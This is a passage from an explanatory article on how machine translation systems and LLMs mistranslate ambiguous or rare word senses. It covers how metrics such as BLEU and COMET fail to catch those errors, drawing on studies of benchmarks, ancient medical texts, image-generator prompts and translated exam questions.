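| Russian | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Chinese | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Bulgarian | 0.79 | 0.71 | – | – |
| Dutch | 0.96 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Slovene | 0.56 | 0.67 | – | – |

Except in Chinese, the scores rank the systems in mostly the same order as DiBiMT, but this doesn't show that they detect wrong senses. As Martelli and colleagues point out, a system that is good with ambiguous words is probably good at translation in general. A score that excluded ambiguous words could therefore produce much the same ranking.

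Accuracy on DiBiMT rises by about 15 points from the smallest to the largest NLLB-200 model in the comparison, but all four metrics improve only modestly. A developer who looked only at BLEU or COMET might decide that the larger model was hardly worth its extra cost. M2M100 also ranks differently on most of the metrics than on DiBiMT, which suggests that a system can translate ordinary text fairly well and still be poor at ambiguous words.

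This comparison is weak because accuracy and COMET are measured in different units. A small rise in COMET can reflect a real improvement, so the modest gains alone don't prove that the metric missed something. But Hangya and colleagues' training experiment showed a similar pattern, with BLEU barely rising while the score for missing senses doubled.

Martelli and colleagues could not tell whether the metrics or the test sentences were more to blame, since Flores-200 and Medline probably contain fewer ambiguous words than DiBiMT. In 2025, the organisers of WMT's general translation task urged researchers to stop using easy test sets. Harder test sets would reveal more wrong-sense errors only if they contained more rare senses, because a sentence with no ambiguous nouns can still be hard to translate if its grammar is difficult or it uses slang.

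### When the average hides serious errors

Average scores can hide other serious mistakes. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) tested three LLMs from 2025 on two works by the ancient Greek physician Galen. One explains his theory of the body's qualities, and the other is a collection of drug recipes. Specialists checked 30 translations of passages from each work. They found 5 critical errors in the theoretical work and 57 in the recipes, yet the average COMET score for the recipes was only four points lower, at 76 compared with 80.

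BLEU fell much further, from 33 to 17, but this exaggerated the difference in quality. When the researchers left out the three hardest recipe passages, the specialists' average scores for the two works differed by only about two points out of 100, yet BLEU was still 47% lower for the recipes. One likely reason is that BLEU was calculated against two published English translations of the theoretical work, but against a single translation of the recipes, made for the study. The LLMs may also have seen the published translations in training and reused some of their wording.

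Over all 60 translations, COMET scores correlated with the specialists' scores at 0.60 and BLEU scores at 0.45. None of the seven metrics tested could separate the better translations from the merely good ones, so a metric score is little help in judging whether a particular translation is safe to use.

### Is a low weight fair?

The rarity of a word sense partly justifies giving it little weight in a score for ordinary text. A developer who improved rare senses at the expense of common ones could make the system worse for nearly everyone.

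But the importance of an error depends on its cost as well as its frequency, and BLEU takes no account of cost. The specialists who read the Galen translations used a score that does:

score = 100 − 100 × (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × critical errors) / number of words

A minor error lowers the score of a 214-word passage by about half a point, and a critical error lowers it by almost 12. Zainaldin and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that failed any passage with a critical error, which lowered the pass rate for the drug recipes from 63% to 43%. They consider the stricter rule appropriate for readers who can't check a translation against the original, while an expert might be able to spot and fix the occasional bad error.

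People who send a message through a translation app usually can't read the translation, and the recipient may never see the original. A recipient might guess that "a gunshot of whiskey" is a mistake. But if a translated contract uses the wrong sense of a legal term and the sentence still reads plausibly, neither party has much reason to suspect an error.

*AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026), an article in the Swedish business publication Realtid, reports experts' warnings that important errors become harder to find as the text sounds more natural. *Using new language technologies and machine translation*, from the Canadian government's Translation Bureau, also cautions that free online tools make "meaning errors that are sometimes difficult to detect". Its example is a system that assumes a doctor is a man, so the warning covers more than word-sense errors. Neither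 source measures how many errors readers miss.

The amount of text matters too. According to Colliander, Google said in spring 2026 that Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month, or about 33 billion a day. Jurafsky and Martin give hundreds of billions a day, so the true volume is uncertain. At a hypothetical rate of one wrong sense per 10,000 words, a trillion words would contain 100 million such errors, though a total that large would sound alarming for almost any kind of error. For one user, the same rate would mean a wrong sense in about one of every twenty 500-word texts, which may be acceptable for restaurant reviews but not for instructions about medicines.

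### Prompts for pictures

In some products, the user never sees the translation. Many image generators work best in English, so developers often have a program translate prompts from other languages first. The Russian word *svidanie* means a romantic meeting, but its English translation, "date", can also mean a fruit or a day on the calendar, so the generator may draw the fruit.

Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, simulated this with short Russian prompts for 37 senses of 17 ambiguous English words. A program translated each prompt into English, and the image generator Playground 2.5 drew pictures from the translations. On average, 50% of the pictures showed a sense that was not in the Russian prompt.

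"Date" is a correct translation of *svidanie*, so these are not wrong-sense errors in translation. The translation replaces a clear word with an ambiguous one, and the generator then uses the wrong meaning. Such a translation could get perfect BLEU and COMET scores even though it fails to convey the intended meaning to the generator.

The 50% also doesn't measure how often real users would see errors, because the researchers chose words that are ambiguous in English and gave the generator almost no context. A generator that always drew the same sense of each word would fail 20 of the 37 requests (54%), so a result near 50% is roughly what one would expect when the prompt contains no clue. Playground 2.5 was also the most likely of the 11 generators they tested to mix several senses of a word in one picture.

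As a remedy, they had an LLM expand each prompt into a longer description in Russian, where the meaning was still clear, before translating it. The English version then contained more words that fitted the intended sense, and the share of pictures showing an unintended sense fell to 22%.

### Translated exam questions

Researchers often test LLMs in other languages with machine translations of English exams, so a word translated in the wrong sense can change a question without anyone noticing. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines DeepL's translations of five such exams into 20 European languages. In one question about a moral judgment, DeepL translated "Wrong" into French as *Faux*, which means factually false. An LLM that answered the English question correctly got the French one wrong.

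Some odd nouns in these translations are not wrong-sense errors. A Danish question has *foderet* ("the feed") where the English has "liner", which turns an act of cleaning into an act of feeding. No sense of "liner" means feed, so this is a hallucination by Martelli and colleagues' definition. A German science question mentions *terrestrische Pflanzen* ("terrestrial plants") where one would expect planets, but the mistake is in the English original, which DeepL translated faithfully.

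LLMs were about 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer a question correctly when its translation contained an error, even after Thellmann and colleagues allowed for faults in the English original and for whether the LLM could answer the question in English. But this figure covers every kind of translation error, including a Slovene arithmetic problem in which feet became metres, and the study doesn't show how much of the drop came from word-sense errors.

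### Technical terms in Galen

Some words in Galen's Greek have both a general and a technical sense. *Energeia* can mean "activity" or "function", and *pepsis* can mean "concoction" or "digestion". A translator has to decide which sense Galen intended, and specialists sometimes disagree.

The worst failures, though, came from rare words. All three LLMs did badly on two recipe passages full of rare ingredient names, scoring 0, 22 and 66 out of 100 on one of them. Passages with rarer terms scored lower, with a correlation of −0.97 between rarity and score. This is mainly evidence about rare words, not rare senses of familiar words. Terminology accounted for about 75% of the errors in the recipes, but the specialists did not count wrong senses separately from other terminology errors.

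### Why nobody knows the overall rate

None of this evidence shows how often everyday translation systems produce wrong-sense errors. DiBiMT deliberately overrepresents rare senses, the picture experiment used hand-picked words, and the studies of exams and of Galen group wrong senses with other errors.

Measuring the rate of word-sense errors in everyday use would require a random sample of what people translate, much of which is private. People who read both languages would have to check the sample, and for some words they would need to ask the writer what they meant. If one word in 10,000 had the wrong sense, the checkers would have to read about a million words to find 100 errors, and sampling error alone could still put the estimated rate off by about 20% either way. They would also have to repeat the work for each language and each major new model.

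An LLM could do some of the reading, but it would miss many errors. Thellmann and colleagues had professional translators and linguists mark the errors in 225 translated exam items, then asked several models to do the same. GPT-5.2 did best but found only 44% of the passages the people had marked. A version of COMET that marks individual errors found 32%. Some of the misses may be differences of opinion, since only one person checked each language and the models sometimes marked different words for the same problem.
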